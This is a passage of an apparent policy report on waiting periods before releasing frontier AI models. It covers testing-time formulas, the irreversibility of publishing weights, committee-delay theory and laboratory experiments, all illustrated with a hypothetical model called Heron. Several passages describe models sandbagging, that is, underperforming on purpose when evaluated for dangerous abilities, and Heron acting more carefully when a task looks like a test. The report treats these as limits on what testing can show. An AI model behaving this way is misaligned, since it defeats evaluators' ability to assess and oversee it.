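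The number of trials depends more on computing power than on time, though, because a hundred copies of a model can take the same test in the time one takes. A longer wait is necessary only when a single trial is long, like Heron's twelve days in a simulated company network, or when people have to read the results. Otherwise, a regulator who wants a tighter bound could ask for more trials without lengthening the wait.

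The trials also have to be independent and cover the right cases. Three thousand rewordings of one request carry much less information than 3,000 different requests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, applies the rule to subgroups as well. If only 60 of 3,000 trials gave the model access to a bank account, the bound for that situation is 5%, whatever the overall figure is. For any report of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking first how thorough the search was, and second how many people it covered and for how long. Knowing the dates of Heron's clean waiting period answers only a small part of the second question.

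*Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries in a city. If 99% of residents report that they haven't been burgled, that is much better evidence that no burglaries happened than the same report from 10%, assuming the residents are truthful. AI models may not be truthful in tests. Bova and colleagues cite tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research in which models deliberately underperformed when evaluators were checking for dangerous abilities. A model that recognises a test and behaves well throughout it will do so as readily on day 60 as on day 1.

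In the formula, such a defect has a detection rate of zero. Suppose that half of all serious defects are of this kind and that testers find the other half at a rate of 0.05. The best wait falls from 32 days to 18, and if testers find nothing in that time, a 7% chance of a defect remains. Even an endless wait would leave a 5% chance. Better tests could lower that figure, for example ones that the model can't tell from ordinary work.

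### Ending the wait early

The length of a fixed wait does not depend on what happens during it. If the responsible official can end it early, the best rule is to release the model on the day when the probability of a remaining defect falls to c/(rL), which is 2% in the 32-day example. If the official also releases the model as soon as testers find and fix the defect, the expected cost drops only from 52 to about 50, because most models have no defect and still wait nearly the whole period.

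The gain is larger when early evidence can tell models apart. Suppose half of all models are minor upgrades with a 1% chance of a serious defect and the other half are new designs with a 19% chance. The average is still 10%, so a regulator who has to treat them all alike would choose 32 days. If a first day of screening shows which kind each model is, the best policy is to release the upgrades immediately and hold the new designs for 45 days, which lowers the average loss from 52 to about 38. A regulator who uses the evidence honestly never does worse with a flexible rule, because they can still hold every model for the same period.

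That condition is hard to meet when the company knows more than the regulator. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a company that learns privately about the harms of its technology and would develop it further than the regulator would, even if both held the same beliefs. The regulator doesn't know what the company might learn, or how fast. In the paper's model, the rule with the best worst-case result lets the company respond to what it learns up to a hard limit, then makes the company stop regardless of what it believes.

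The limit protects the regulator against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which a company becomes slightly more confident after nothing goes wrong for a while and continues past the point where the regulator would have stopped. If the regulator is learning too, the best limit changes only with the regulator's own beliefs. Their limit is on the amount of development, not the number of days. If the same reasoning applies to a waiting period, a company's private confidence shouldn't shorten the wait, but evidence the regulator has examined could.

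### Learning in the lab and learning from use

The calculations so far assume that safety information arrives while the model is waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes the same assumption about a whole economy. It models how fast industries should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous, when some of them won't be able to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, and a disaster, if there is going to be one, takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the probability has dropped to about 8%, by the same calculation as for a waiting period in which no problems are found.

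It is then best to adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the industries where it could do least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. The faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly because its potential damage grows along with its abilities. Private companies bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too early. One remedy in the paper is a waiting period for only the most dangerous industries, which could not use the technology until a set date. These adoption times depend on the assumed 20 years and can't be used to decide whether a frontier model should wait for 14 days or 90.

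The result also relies on people learning about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only through use. If people learn by doing and can reverse the adoption, it is best to adopt faster. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period but, if harmful, also does damage of 5 per period, and the next period counts for 90% as much as this one. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 20%. If one period of use shows whether the technology is harmful and people can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to about 32%.

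Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimist more cautious, while a pessimist may still want a little adoption to learn from it. So the case for a wait depends on which dangers laboratory testing can reveal. Gans thinks such testing works best when a product behaves the same way inside and outside the lab, and worst when the harm depends on how people respond, such as students losing motivation because an AI system can do their homework. An evaluator would learn very little about that effect on students during a waiting period. But an evaluator can study beforehand whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and nobody should want to find that out after release.

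Most regulators can learn about a product both before and after approving it. *Regulation with Experimentation* combines costly testing before approval with continued learning afterwards, and the regulator withdraws the product once the news is bad enough. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, consider activities that are expensive to undo and whose effects become known only after they begin. The cost of undoing them affects whether a regulator should promise never to reopen the decision.

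### When nobody can undo the release

Suppose a company releases a model but keeps it on its own machines. A defect does harm worth 10 a day, users take 10 days on average to notice it, and the company then withdraws the model, so the total loss is 100. With p = 0.1, a detection rate of 0.05 and a delay cost of 1, pLr is 0.5, which is less than the delay cost, so the best wait is zero. If the company instead publishes the weights and people go on using their copies for 1,000 days, the loss is 10,000 and the best wait is 78 days. The defect, the tests and the cost of delay are the same in both cases, but the company can't stop the harm from published weights after it learns of the defect.

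Economists describe this difference in terms of option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. Publishing the weights gives up that option because the company can't take them back, while access through the company's own machines preserves most of it. A rule could therefore reasonably set a short wait before hosted access and a much longer one before the weights come out. The months of hosted use in between would provide the learning by doing that Gans describes.

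Even a hosted model can cause permanent harm, such as an epidemic, and the theft of its weights is permanent too. Rivals also lower the value of waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), where each weighs the prize for being first against a disaster that would hit both. It does not calculate the best deployment date or the value of the option to wait, and leaves both to later work.

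A harder objection is that some adversaries won't wait for the release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers or use a comparable foreign model. Small organisations defending their own computers usually can't do any of these. Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute and defenders take 1.43 years. After a year, 61% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one, so publishing the weights then would help defenders more than those attackers.

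Opportunistic attackers have little skill and no substitute for the released model, so they gain nearly the full benefit of a release. Copied weights also stay in circulation. Commey counts both points against openness, but each of the paper's four release policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted weights, is best under some assumptions. The argument that a release can't be undone is strongest when the main worry is a large number of amateurs, and weaker when it is a few capable states.

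### Using the time to prepare

A wait can also be useful when testers learn nothing, if defenders use it to prepare. An attacker only has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and distribute a repair and wait for people to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race as a game in which a laboratory chooses how long defenders may use a new model before attackers get it.

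When attackers and defenders get each new model at the same time, attacks in the simulation become more frequent as models improve, and defenders end up hardly better off. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that selected partners could use before the public, giving defenders a head start cuts attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per round. The best head start in that case is 24 weekly rounds, or 168 days, with two software flaws, and 12 rounds with one.

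The 168-day estimate is only as reliable as its inputs. Landolt and colleagues got the speeds of attack and defence from a panel of five simulated experts, all running on an OpenAI model, and they set the cost of delay at a level where the choice of window isn't trivial. As that cost rises, the best window gets shorter. The finding that some head start is best is more robust than the estimate of its length, and it held in 80% to 95% of their random variations, depending on the model.

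A head start works only if defenders finish before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. With Commey's figure for attackers and an average of 60 days for defenders to put protection in place, a 30-day head start works about 38% of the time and a 90-day one about 71%. This is a reason for long waits that doesn't depend on the detection rate, though it applies mainly to hacking, where defenders can repair specific flaws.

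The remaining assumption is that developers can fix whatever they find without further time or effort. Correcting one bad behavior may be quick, but nobody yet knows how to correct a model's general tendency to pursue goals that its developers didn't intend. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the speed of safety research as the main unknown. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would carry about 57 times the permitted monthly risk of catastrophe if researchers learned nothing new about safety. They would have to halve the risk almost six times to reach the limit. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work would take at least 17 months. At that speed, a 90-day wait is enough for about one halving, and neither Amodei's proposal nor Anthropic's trial requires a company to devote all its computing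 power to safety.

Gan's scenario allows a year of delay before a rival catches up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can both keep the risk under the ceiling and meet that deadline. The assumed productivity comes from the AI Futures Project's judgments, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

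## Why delay can make a divided board share what it knows

In the testing formula, a day of delay is worth something only if testers might find a defect that day. Delay can also help a board whose members together already have the evidence but have reasons not to share it honestly. *Delay in Strategic Information Aggregation* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2010) shows how, using a committee that receives no outside evidence while it votes. In the model, members learn only from each other's votes, and delay is only a penalty for disagreeing.

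The three economists have in mind committees such as a marketing manager and a research manager choosing how to enter a new market, or professors from different fields hiring a colleague. They don't discuss AI. This report uses the board deciding on Heron's release to illustrate their model, and real boards differ from the model in ways that affect the result.

### Two members who can't prove what they know

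The version in *Optimal Delay in Committees* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2012) has two members and two options. Suppose the developer's representative leans towards releasing Heron and the safety representative leans towards holding it back. There are three possible situations. Release may be the right choice for both, holding back may be the right choice for both, or their interests may differ, so that they would disagree even if each knew everything the other knew. The table gives the payoffs, with the developer's representative first in each pair.

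| Board's decision | Release is right for both | Interests conflict | Holding back is right for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1, 1 | 1, 1 − 2λ | 1 − 2λ, 1 − 2λ |
| Hold back | 1 − 2λ, 1 − 2λ | 1 − 2λ, 1 | 1, 1 |

The number λ measures how much is at stake. A member's payoff is 2λ lower from a wrong decision than from the right one, and λ lower on average from a coin flip.

The developer's representative knows whether release is right for both members, perhaps because engineers traced Heron's one alarming test score to a broken test. The safety representative knows whether holding back is right for both, perhaps from a confidential account of an accident at another laboratory. Neither can prove what they know. A member who knows that the option they prefer is right for both is "informed", and one who doesn't is "uninformed".

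An uninformed member can't tell whether interests conflict or whether the other member is informed. The degree of conflict, γ, is the probability they assign to conflict. If γ is 0.6, an uninformed safety representative thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer merely wants the release and a 40% chance that the developer knows it is right for everyone.

Suppose they vote once, and a coin flip settles any disagreement. Informed members vote for their favourite. An uninformed member can insist on their own favourite or concede by voting for the other's. If interests conflict, conceding costs λ whatever the other member does. It turns a coin flip into a defeat if the other insists, and a victory into a coin flip if the other concedes too. If the other member is informed, conceding gains λ, because the board makes the right decision instead of flipping a coin. On average, conceding is therefore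 worth

(1 − γ)λ − γλ = λ(1 − 2γ)

This is positive when γ is below 1/2, so uninformed members concede and the board uses everything its members know. When γ is above 1/2, everyone insists, so the vote is always tied and a coin toss settles it, even when both members would have agreed after an honest conversation.

Damiano and colleagues prove that when γ is above 1/2, no decision procedure makes both members better off than a coin flip unless they can make payments to each other or impose a delay. Payments would work, for example if a member who insists has to compensate the other. But a developer who paid a safety representative to accept a launch would cause a scandal. Committees can rarely use money this way, but they can impose a delay.

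### A delay that nobody has to sit through

Now suppose that if both members insist, the board waits before it flips the coin, at a cost of δ to each of them. This is a delay after disagreement. Insisting against an informed member now costs λ + δ instead of λ. If uninformed members expect each other to concede, they will do so as long as (1 − γ)(λ + δ) is at least γλ, which means

δ ≥ λ(2γ − 1)/(1 − γ)

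If the delay is at least this long, every uninformed member concedes. Two informed members can't oppose each other, because release and holding back can't both be right for everyone. At least one member therefore always concedes, and the delay never happens.

With λ = 1, the loss from the threatened delay must be at least 0.5 when γ is 0.6, 2 when it is 0.75 and 8 when it is 0.9. If each member would accept a 100-day delay to get the right decision instead of the wrong one, λ equals the loss from a 50-day delay, and the shortest delays that meet these thresholds are 25, 100 and 400 days.

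### Why the same wait for everyone doesn't work

A waiting period on every release doesn't have this effect. If the board must wait 90 days whether it releases, holds back or ties, each member loses the value of those 90 days whether they insist or concede, so conceding is still worth λ(1 − 2γ). With γ at 0.75, both members still insist, and the board flips its coin three months later. Anthropic's 14-day trial applies regardless of anyone's vote, so if it produces safety information, it must do so in another way, such as through longer tests.

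The agency in Amodei's legal proposal could extend the wait. If it did so after a dispute with the company, the extension would work more like the penalty in the model, but it would fall mostly on the company, which changes the model's result.

Damiano and colleagues find that delay can sometimes help after an agreement too, provided it is shorter than the delay after a tie. Suppose γ = 0.58 and the longest possible delay lowers payoffs by 0.3. Every uninformed member votes honestly if the board imposes that delay after a tie, a shorter one that lowers payoffs by about 0.21 when exactly one member concedes, and none when both do. Winning the vote then brings a delay, so pretending to be informed is less attractive. This still requires the delay to vary with how members voted.

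### When the board can't threaten a long enough delay

Few people would believe a 400-day threat, because once the board had tied, both members would rather drop the penalty than lose more than a year. Damiano and colleagues therefore assume a limit, Δ, on the delay that a board can credibly impose after any one vote. Suppose Δ is 0.3, or 15 days on the same scale.

When γ is 0.565 or less, a 15-day threat is enough and nobody has to wait. At γ = 0.6 it falls short of the 25 days needed. An uninformed member then insists with probability

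(γλ − (1 − γ)(λ + Δ))/(γΔ) = 0.08/0.18

which is about 44%. The members sometimes do serve the delay and then flip the coin anyway. Even so, they do better than with an immediate coin flip, by an average of about 11 days' worth of delay each. If they could share their evidence freely, they would gain about 29 days.

At γ = 0.65 the same formula gives exactly 100%, so both members always insist, and the delay only adds 15 days before the coin flip.

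The board can do better at γ = 0.65 by voting up to four times, with delays of 0.3, 0.2725, 0.2725 and 0.3 after successive ties. In the first vote, uninformed members concede about 36% of the time. A tie makes each uninformed member think the other is more likely to be informed, because an informed member would have insisted, while an uninformed one might have conceded. The degree of conflict, γ, therefore drops from 0.65 to 0.545. Nobody concedes in the second and third votes. In the fourth, all uninformed members concede, because γ is now below 0.565 and the threat of one more delay is enough to make them.

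The two votes in which nobody changes position make the first vote work by lengthening the expected wait for a member who insists at the start and meets an informed opponent. That wait is about 42 days, much longer than any single delay the board could impose. The members always reach the right decision when one decision suits both. On average, though, they gain only about three of a possible 26 days over an immediate coin flip, because the waiting uses up most of the benefit.

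With somewhat more conflict, the best schedule alternates between votes in which uninformed members concede as much as they can be induced to and votes in which they don't concede at all. At γ = 0.67, it has six votes, and two of the delays last less than a day. No real board could measure its disagreement precisely enough to write such a schedule. Above about 0.68, no schedule justifies its delays, and the members do best to flip the coin at once.

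| Degree of conflict, with λ = 1 and Δ = 0.3 | Best procedure | Do members wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | One vote, no delay | No |
| 0.5 to 0.565 | One vote with a threatened delay | No, because the threat is enough |
| 0.565 to 0.605 | One vote with the longest credible delay after a tie | Sometimes |
| 0.605 to 0.68 | Several votes with unequal delays and a final vote | Often |
| Above 0.68 | Immediate coin flip | No |

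Changing the two numbers moves the boundaries but not the order of the procedures, except that the longer schedules disappear if the credible delay is more than about 0.41λ. The alternating pattern also holds in the published version, *Optimal delay in committees* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2021), when members value a later decision less instead of losing a fixed amount for each day of delay.

Threatening a longer delay can lead to less waiting. At γ = 0.6, a board that can credibly threaten a 25-day delay never waits, while one that can threaten only 15 days often does. A law might make the longer threat credible, because members can't repeal it after an argument as easily as they can change their own rules. But if one member misjudges the situation and insists, both have to wait out the whole delay, which Damiano and colleagues see as a drawback of very long penalties.

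### How a deadline changes the talks

Boards usually talk continuously instead of voting at fixed intervals. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, let either member concede at any moment, charge both for every day that passes, and settle the matter by a coin flip if they reach the deadline without agreeing. In their model, the best deadline is zero when conflict is low, because the members would agree at once anyway. It is also zero when conflict is very high. In between, the best length is

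(β/κ) × (γ*/2 + ln((1 − γ*)/(1 − γ)))

Here β is what a member gains from getting their favourite when both options are equally good, and κ is the loss from a day's delay. The threshold γ* is the degree of conflict above which an immediate vote fails.

Suppose each member would accept 60 days of delay to get their favourite, and that choosing a good option over a bad one is worth twice as much. Then γ* is 1/2. The best deadline is about 36 days when γ is 0.65 and 46 days when it is 0.7, and beyond about 0.75 it is better not to negotiate. With the 36-day deadline, uninformed members concede at a slowly rising rate for the first 21 days. Nobody concedes for the next 15 days, and on the last day every remaining uninformed member does.

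An outside official would find those 15 days hard to interpret. The members could be stalling, as in this example, where the uninformed ones plan to concede at the last moment, or they could be deadlocked, with nobody intending to concede. Damiano and colleagues find that extending the deadline makes members worse off if they are stalling and better off if they are deadlocked. A random deadline doesn't help in either case, because members need to know when the talks will end.

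Unlike a waiting period, this deadline is the longest the talks can last, and an agreement ends them immediately. Damiano and colleagues give a legal example that is somewhere between the two. Many places require couples to live apart before a divorce, and in Virginia they must do so for a year if they are disputing arrangements for a child, but six months if they aren't. The theory from Damiano and colleagues also gives a longer time when there is more conflict, up to a point.

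*Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) shows that extra time can also prevent an agreement. In Ginzburg's model, two factions must both approve a project that will benefit only one of them, and news of which one will benefit may arrive at any moment. Once it does, the losing faction blocks the project for good. The committee tends to wait too long, so a deadline often helps and a longer wait would not. Two rival laboratories could be in the same position if they had to agree on a safety standard before knowing whose models it would favour. But the news in Ginzburg's model is about who gains, and news about whether an AI model is dangerous could be worth waiting for.

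### Members who would rather someone else did the testing

So far the members have had their evidence from the start. If they have to find it, delay creates a different problem, even when they all want the same thing. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) models two partners who each put their own effort into searching for useful findings. They can hide what they find, and either can end the search early. Campbell and colleagues mention committees as one application.

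Suppose two evaluators are testing Heron. An evaluator working at full speed finds something useful every ten days on average, but the effort lowers that evaluator's own payoff by 5 a day. The first finding is worth 100 to each of them and a second is worth 20, while each day of delay lowers each evaluator's payoff by 0.5. With a nine-day limit, both work at full speed. With a 60-day limit, each hopes the other will find something first, so they work at a tenth of full speed for the first 35 days. An evaluator who finds something during that time reports it and ends the search.

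In the last 25 days they work harder, especially towards the end, but now an evaluator who finds something keeps quiet so that the other will keep looking. If neither finds anything, each has done about 13 days of full-time work in 60 days.

A fixed waiting period would probably make the silence worse. Evaluators in this model report early findings because doing so saves them the rest of the delay. If the release date is fixed, reporting on day 5 saves no time and may lead a colleague to relax. Someone who finds a problem still wants the board to know by the day of the decision, but has no reason to mention it before then.

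Campbell and colleagues find that requiring evaluators to share every finding at once can backfire, because it encourages them to rely on each other's work. With a well-chosen deadline, the partners are better off when findings are private. That result depends on the partners being honest when the decision comes, so it applies to evaluators who want the same outcome and not to a divided board.

Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, review another remedy for committee members leaving the work to others. A committee that favours an option can commit beforehand to requiring stronger evidence for it than members will want when they vote. A board inclined to release Heron would set a high standard of proof before seeing any results. Its members would then have to look for evidence to get the release they want, though the board would sometimes hold back a model it would have preferred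 to release.

### How real boards compare

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new term for AI. Under the accord, as described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have an independent board committee that oversees its safety controls, receives reports from staff and from internal and external auditors, and makes sure the problems they find get fixed.

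The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms partly as "police yourselves". The accord doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The duties Mascellino lists don't include a vote on each release or a delay if the committee splits.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent board committee with authority to delay a launch until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Disagreement among members does not by itself cause a delay. Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before either company deployed them. It is the only one of these bodies in which two organisations decided together.

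Damiano and colleagues' result depends on members having private evidence. The directors on a company's safety committee mostly read the same reports, and the people who know something else work at lower levels, like the Larkspur engineer who noticed that Heron behaves more carefully when a task looks like a test. Threatening the directors with a delay doesn't bring them that observation. The joint board fit the paper's assumption better, because OpenAI knew more about the training and testing of its models and Microsoft knew more about its own products and customers.

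In the theoretical model, the evidence is also impossible to verify, whereas much of the evidence about an AI model can be verified. An auditor can read transcripts, rerun a test or check which version produced a result, and a board that can demand this evidence has less need of a penalty. The theory applies better to concerns that remain after an inspection, such as an engineer's doubt about whether a repair will last or a manager's sense that the team rushed the tests.

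The penalty could silence that kind of doubt. In the model, an informed member insists despite the delay because they know they are right. A safety representative with a worry but no firm conclusion is like an uninformed member, so the threat of delay pushes them to concede and allow the launch. That is the right result if the developer has decisive evidence, but if the developer only wants to sell the product, the board loses a warning it might have wanted to investigate.

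The members also have to lean in opposite directions. Delay would have hurt both Microsoft and OpenAI because both expected to earn money from a release, but neither had an obvious reason to argue for holding a model back. Appointing a committed opponent of AI development would create disagreement, but perhaps too much. Li and Suen find that a committee with extreme and opposite biases is acceptable to many kinds of decision-maker but provides little useful expertise, and that decision-makers should choose members less partisan than themselves.

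The assumption least likely to hold is that delay hurts everyone equally. A developer loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors. A safety representative may lose nothing, and one who wants the model held back may welcome the delay. Suppose that delay doesn't hurt the safety representative, while γ is 0.75 and λ is worth 50 days as before. The safety representative then always insists, because in this model they are never certain that release is right. An uninformed developer's representative gives way once the threat reaches 25 days, instead of the 100 days needed when delay hurts both members.

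If the developer's representative knows that release is right for both members, they insist on it and wait 25 days, and then a coin flip decides. Half of the models that both members would have wanted to release are not released, and the board learns nothing from the safety representative's vote. The safety representative is biased toward release instead if they are an official whose minister wants a quick launch, or an evaluator who depends on the company for future work.

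A board could try to make delay equally burdensome for both sides, for example by making the safety body pay for the extra testing or report publicly on each day of delay. But then the safety body might concede because it couldn't afford more testing.

Members must also be unable to avoid the delay. According to press reports in 2024, Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model with users in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval. A company that can start using a model before the vote has little reason to fear the delay that follows a tie.

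## Laboratory experiments on paying to wait

The testing formula and the committee model both assume that people respond sensibly to the drawbacks of a delay. Economists can check this in a laboratory by charging people for every minute they wait, or by making them wait before they choose. A delay can improve a decision by allowing more evidence to arrive or by giving people time to think more calmly about what they already know. A regulator who wants better evidence has to make sure that somebody collects it during the wait, but a wait could produce calmer decisions even if nobody ran any tests.

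### Stopping too soon and waiting too long

Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2022), in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, measured the value of more evidence. At Princeton, 254 participants tried to guess which of two equally likely answers, A or B, a computer had picked, and earned $2 if they were right. A display showed the current probability that the answer was A. It fluctuated but tended to move towards the correct answer, and every minute of watching cost 40 cents. Some participants decided alone, and others decided in groups of three by majority or unanimous vote. Everyone in a group saw the same display and received the same payoff, so members had no private information or conflicting interests.

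About half of the participants could stop whenever they liked. The rest had to choose a viewing time in advance, and when it ended the computer guessed the more likely answer. Groups that chose in advance used the middle of their three chosen times under majority rule and the longest under unanimity.

| Who decides | Average wait, free to stop | Chance of being right | Average wait, fixed in advance | Chance of being right |
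|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 34 seconds | 77% | 42 seconds | 75% |
| Two of three | 23 seconds | 73% | 36 seconds | 74% |
| All three | 47 seconds | 82% | 40 seconds | 76% |
| Best strategy | 39 seconds | 81% | 30 seconds | 72% |

Participants who could stop at any moment earned about $1.30 a round after paying for their time, while those who fixed a stopping time in advance earned about $1.22. Guessing immediately would have earned $1 on average. The difference supports letting a regulator shorten or lengthen a wait as evidence comes in, although the flexibility added only 7 to 9 cents a round, compared with 12 cents for perfect players.

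Participants lost the difference because those who were free to stop settled for less certainty as time passed. The best rule is to stop at 81% certainty however long that takes, just as the best flexible rule for testing is to release a model once the probability of a remaining defect falls to a set level. But a person deciding alone was about as likely to stop at 76% after a minute as at 80% at the start. If officials behave the same way, a model under review for two months could be approved on evidence they would have rejected in the first week.

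Groups deciding by majority rule hurried most. To see whether this was just a by-product of grouping people, Reshidi and colleagues drew random trios from the participants who had decided alone and worked out when two of the three would have agreed. Real majority groups stopped earlier than these simulated ones. Under majority rule the first two people to agree end the round, so anyone who wants a say has to vote quickly. Unanimous groups behaved like the simulated trios, and they were more accurate because they had to wait for their most cautious member. The journal version, *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2025), again found the best results among groups that could stop at any time and needed unanimity.

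A minimum wait might keep a majority from deciding too hastily. Majority groups were only a point more accurate with fixed times, but Reshidi and colleagues suggest that fixed times may be better when a small committee decides for a large population. Participants chose these times themselves, so the experiment didn't test a minimum imposed by law. Waiting was also more productive than it would be for an AI regulator, because evidence arrived at a steady rate and the display calculated the statistics. If participants had faced a competitor who gained while they waited, groups might well have stopped even sooner.

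Majorities aren't always hasty. In *Voting Rules in Sequential Search by Committees*, committees searched through options and decided when to stop. Those whose members had unrelated preferences searched too long under majority rule. Unanimity again gave the best results for the committee. In *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026) find that in some conditions people vote for their group to buy more information than their own willingness to pay would suggest. A board could therefore ask for more tests than any of its members would have paid for alone.

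### When members want different things

Participants in the Princeton groups all wanted the same result. The experiments closest to the committee model, in which the threat of a delay makes uninformed members concede, involve people who want different results. In *An experimental study of voting with costly delay*, Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos (2016) had committees of three vote until enough members agreed, with a cost for waiting. Each member privately knew which option they preferred and how much they cared. When some members cared much more than others, these committees did better than a simple majority vote, because people with weak preferences gave up first.

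A later experiment, *Voting as a war of attrition* (Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos, 2019), required members to reach consensus. Members who received feedback but could not communicate chose the better option less often, and spent more on waiting, than members who received no feedback. Communication made up the loss. When members could communicate publicly, they wasted less time but often chose the wrong option. Communication within groups improved the choice and had at best a moderate effect on the delay.

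Waiting in these games shows how strongly a member feels, but not necessarily what they know. If a safety representative holds out for 40 days against Heron's release, the other members still have to find out whether the objection rests on a test result or on a general dislike of the company.

### An hour to think, with nothing new to learn

Other experimenters kept the evidence fixed and changed only the time people had to consider it. Many of them had ordinary waiting-period laws in mind. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) describes these laws as putting time between a choice and the action so that people can back out, and contrasts them with cooling-off rules, which let consumers undo a purchase. Only the first kind of rule could work for model weights, because publishing them can't be undone.

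In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) paid 122 online workers $20 to count zeros in tables, a dull task that took about a minute per table. The workers could do 40 tables in the first of two work periods or put some off until the second, which usually meant doing more in total. In the most extreme case, postponing 40 tables meant doing 60 later. Workers who chose immediately put an average of 30 tables in the first period, while those who saw the options and then had to wait an hour before choosing put 35 there. The share of choices that put all the work in the first period was 46% without the wait and 73% with it.

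A third group waited an hour but saw the options only afterwards. They chose about 29 tables in the first period, much like the people who hadn't waited. So the hour helped only people who already knew what they would have to decide. Imas and colleagues repeated the main comparison with 72 people in a laboratory, where they could ban phones and conversation, and found a similar effect of about four tables. Waiting didn't improve participants' scores on a short test of careful reasoning that they hadn't seen beforehand, which again suggests they had used the time to think about one particular choice.

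If the waiting period starts when Larkspur files Heron's fingerprint and the safety case arrives on day 26, officials spend most of the wait in the same position as the third group. They would get more from a shorter period that starts when they receive the evidence, which is roughly how China's filing clock already works.

The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. At a grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, 258 customers received a coupon for a bag of flour that gained another bag each day, up to five bags. Of those who could redeem it on the spot, 25% took the single bag. Of those who had to wait a day for the first bag, 9% took it at the first opportunity. Part of the difference may come from the trouble of returning, since customers in the first group were already in the store.

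In both settings, people were resisting the temptation to take something easy now that would leave them worse off later. A company that wants to launch early faces a similar temptation. But its managers have usually been thinking about the launch for months, so an extra week may not lead them to consider anything new.

### Sleeping on an unfair offer

Bargaining experiments deal with anger more than impatience. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, yet people often reject unfair offers.

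Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran the game online with 1,250 people, 90% of them students. The proposer could offer an even split of 10 euros or keep eight. A day after responders accepted or rejected the offer, an email gave them an unexpected chance to change their minds. When the payment was cash, 40 of 94 responders rejected the unfair split at first and 37 rejected it a day later. In another version, each euro became a ticket in a lottery with six prizes of 500 euros. The tickets were worth the same on average as the cash, but rejections fell from 31 of 112 to 23.

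Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when the stakes seem high. Their evidence is weak, because it rests on eight fewer rejections in one version and three fewer in the other. They have better evidence that people changed their minds because they calmed down rather than because they learned something new. Only one of the responders who switched had talked to anyone about the game in the meantime, and that person denied being influenced.

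Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, found a much larger effect from a much shorter delay. Responders accepted fewer than 20% of low offers without a delay, and 60% to 80% when they had to wait about ten minutes. The effect may have been smaller in the online game because responders had already committed themselves to an answer before their day of reflection, and people don't like to reverse themselves. A review of earlier experiments by Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) found that people accept fewer unfair offers when they have to decide quickly.

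In the ultimatum game, calmer players accept more offers and so earn more. On a release board, however, an angry vote against release may be the right one. Suppose Heron's safety representative is furious on day 26 because Larkspur has handed over only half the logs. By day 30 the anger has faded and the representative votes for release, though the remaining logs are still missing. A cooling-off effect like the one in these experiments would make the board more likely to approve a release without giving it any more information.

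### AI models deciding whether to look

Developers can use AI systems for some of their testing, so it matters whether those systems will look for bad news when looking has a downside. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested four models in the roles of professionals, such as a hospital's clinical director, who had to decide whether to deploy an AI system. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a cancelled launch earned nothing. Before deciding, the model could read a safety report or skip it.

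Tafveez varied the price of the report, the stated chance that it contained a problem, how serious such problems had been in the past, and how the prompt described the evidence. Each model went through all 900 resulting scenarios five times. When the prompt offered a named report directly, Claude Opus 4.8 read it 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68%, and OpenAI's older o3 48%.

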